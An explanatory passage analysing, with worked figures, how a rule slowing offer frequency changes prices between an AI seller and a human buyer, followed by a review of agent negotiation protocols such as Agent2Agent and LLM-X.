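Suppose a site allows daily deliveries only if both sides agree. The buyer values the house at £70,000, and both sides discount at 10% a year. If the AI seller knows her valuation, daily deliveries lower the price from £63,333 to £59,965, so it would refuse them.

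If the AI knows only that her valuation is between £50,000 and £70,000, it does better at the slower pace. With alternating offers and stationary strategies, it can make a serious offer every fifteen minutes without the rule and every two days with it. The rule raises its opening price from £50,034 to £50,457 and its expected profit from £17 to £229.

The buyer may not know whether the AI has worked out her valuation from her searches or earlier emails. Daily deliveries save her £3,368 if it has and cost her £423 if it hasn't. If she has to decide before seeing an offer, and we treat the two cases separately, she should want the rule when she thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the AI has worked out her valuation.

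But the AI accepts daily deliveries only if it doesn't know her valuation, so if it accepts, she learns that she is better off without them. If both sides reason this way, they never agree on the rule, even though each might want it at some point. The site would have to impose it on everyone before the talks begin.

Most of the infrastructure for software agents leaves this choice open. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* points out that Agent2Agent, a Google standard for finding and messaging other agents, specifies how messages travel but doesn't ensure that a negotiation is fair or efficient. More than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent. The paper proposes a layer that checks each message against the negotiation's rules, such as whose turn it is, before delivering it. In trials with two models, a structured protocol raised the agreement rate to 100%, from about 97% and 93% in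 free conversation. Each condition had only 30 negotiations, so the difference was one deal for one model and two for the other.

*LLM-X* lets an offer state how long it is valid, and its gateways can check offers against deadlines or fairness rules, so a minimum interval between offers would fit its design. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025), which covers automated bargaining over cloud computing contracts, finds that Rubinstein's alternating offers are one of the two dominant protocols in research. This protocol's strict turns prevent an agent from sending nine offers in a row, but one side can still reply in a millisecond while the other takes an hour.
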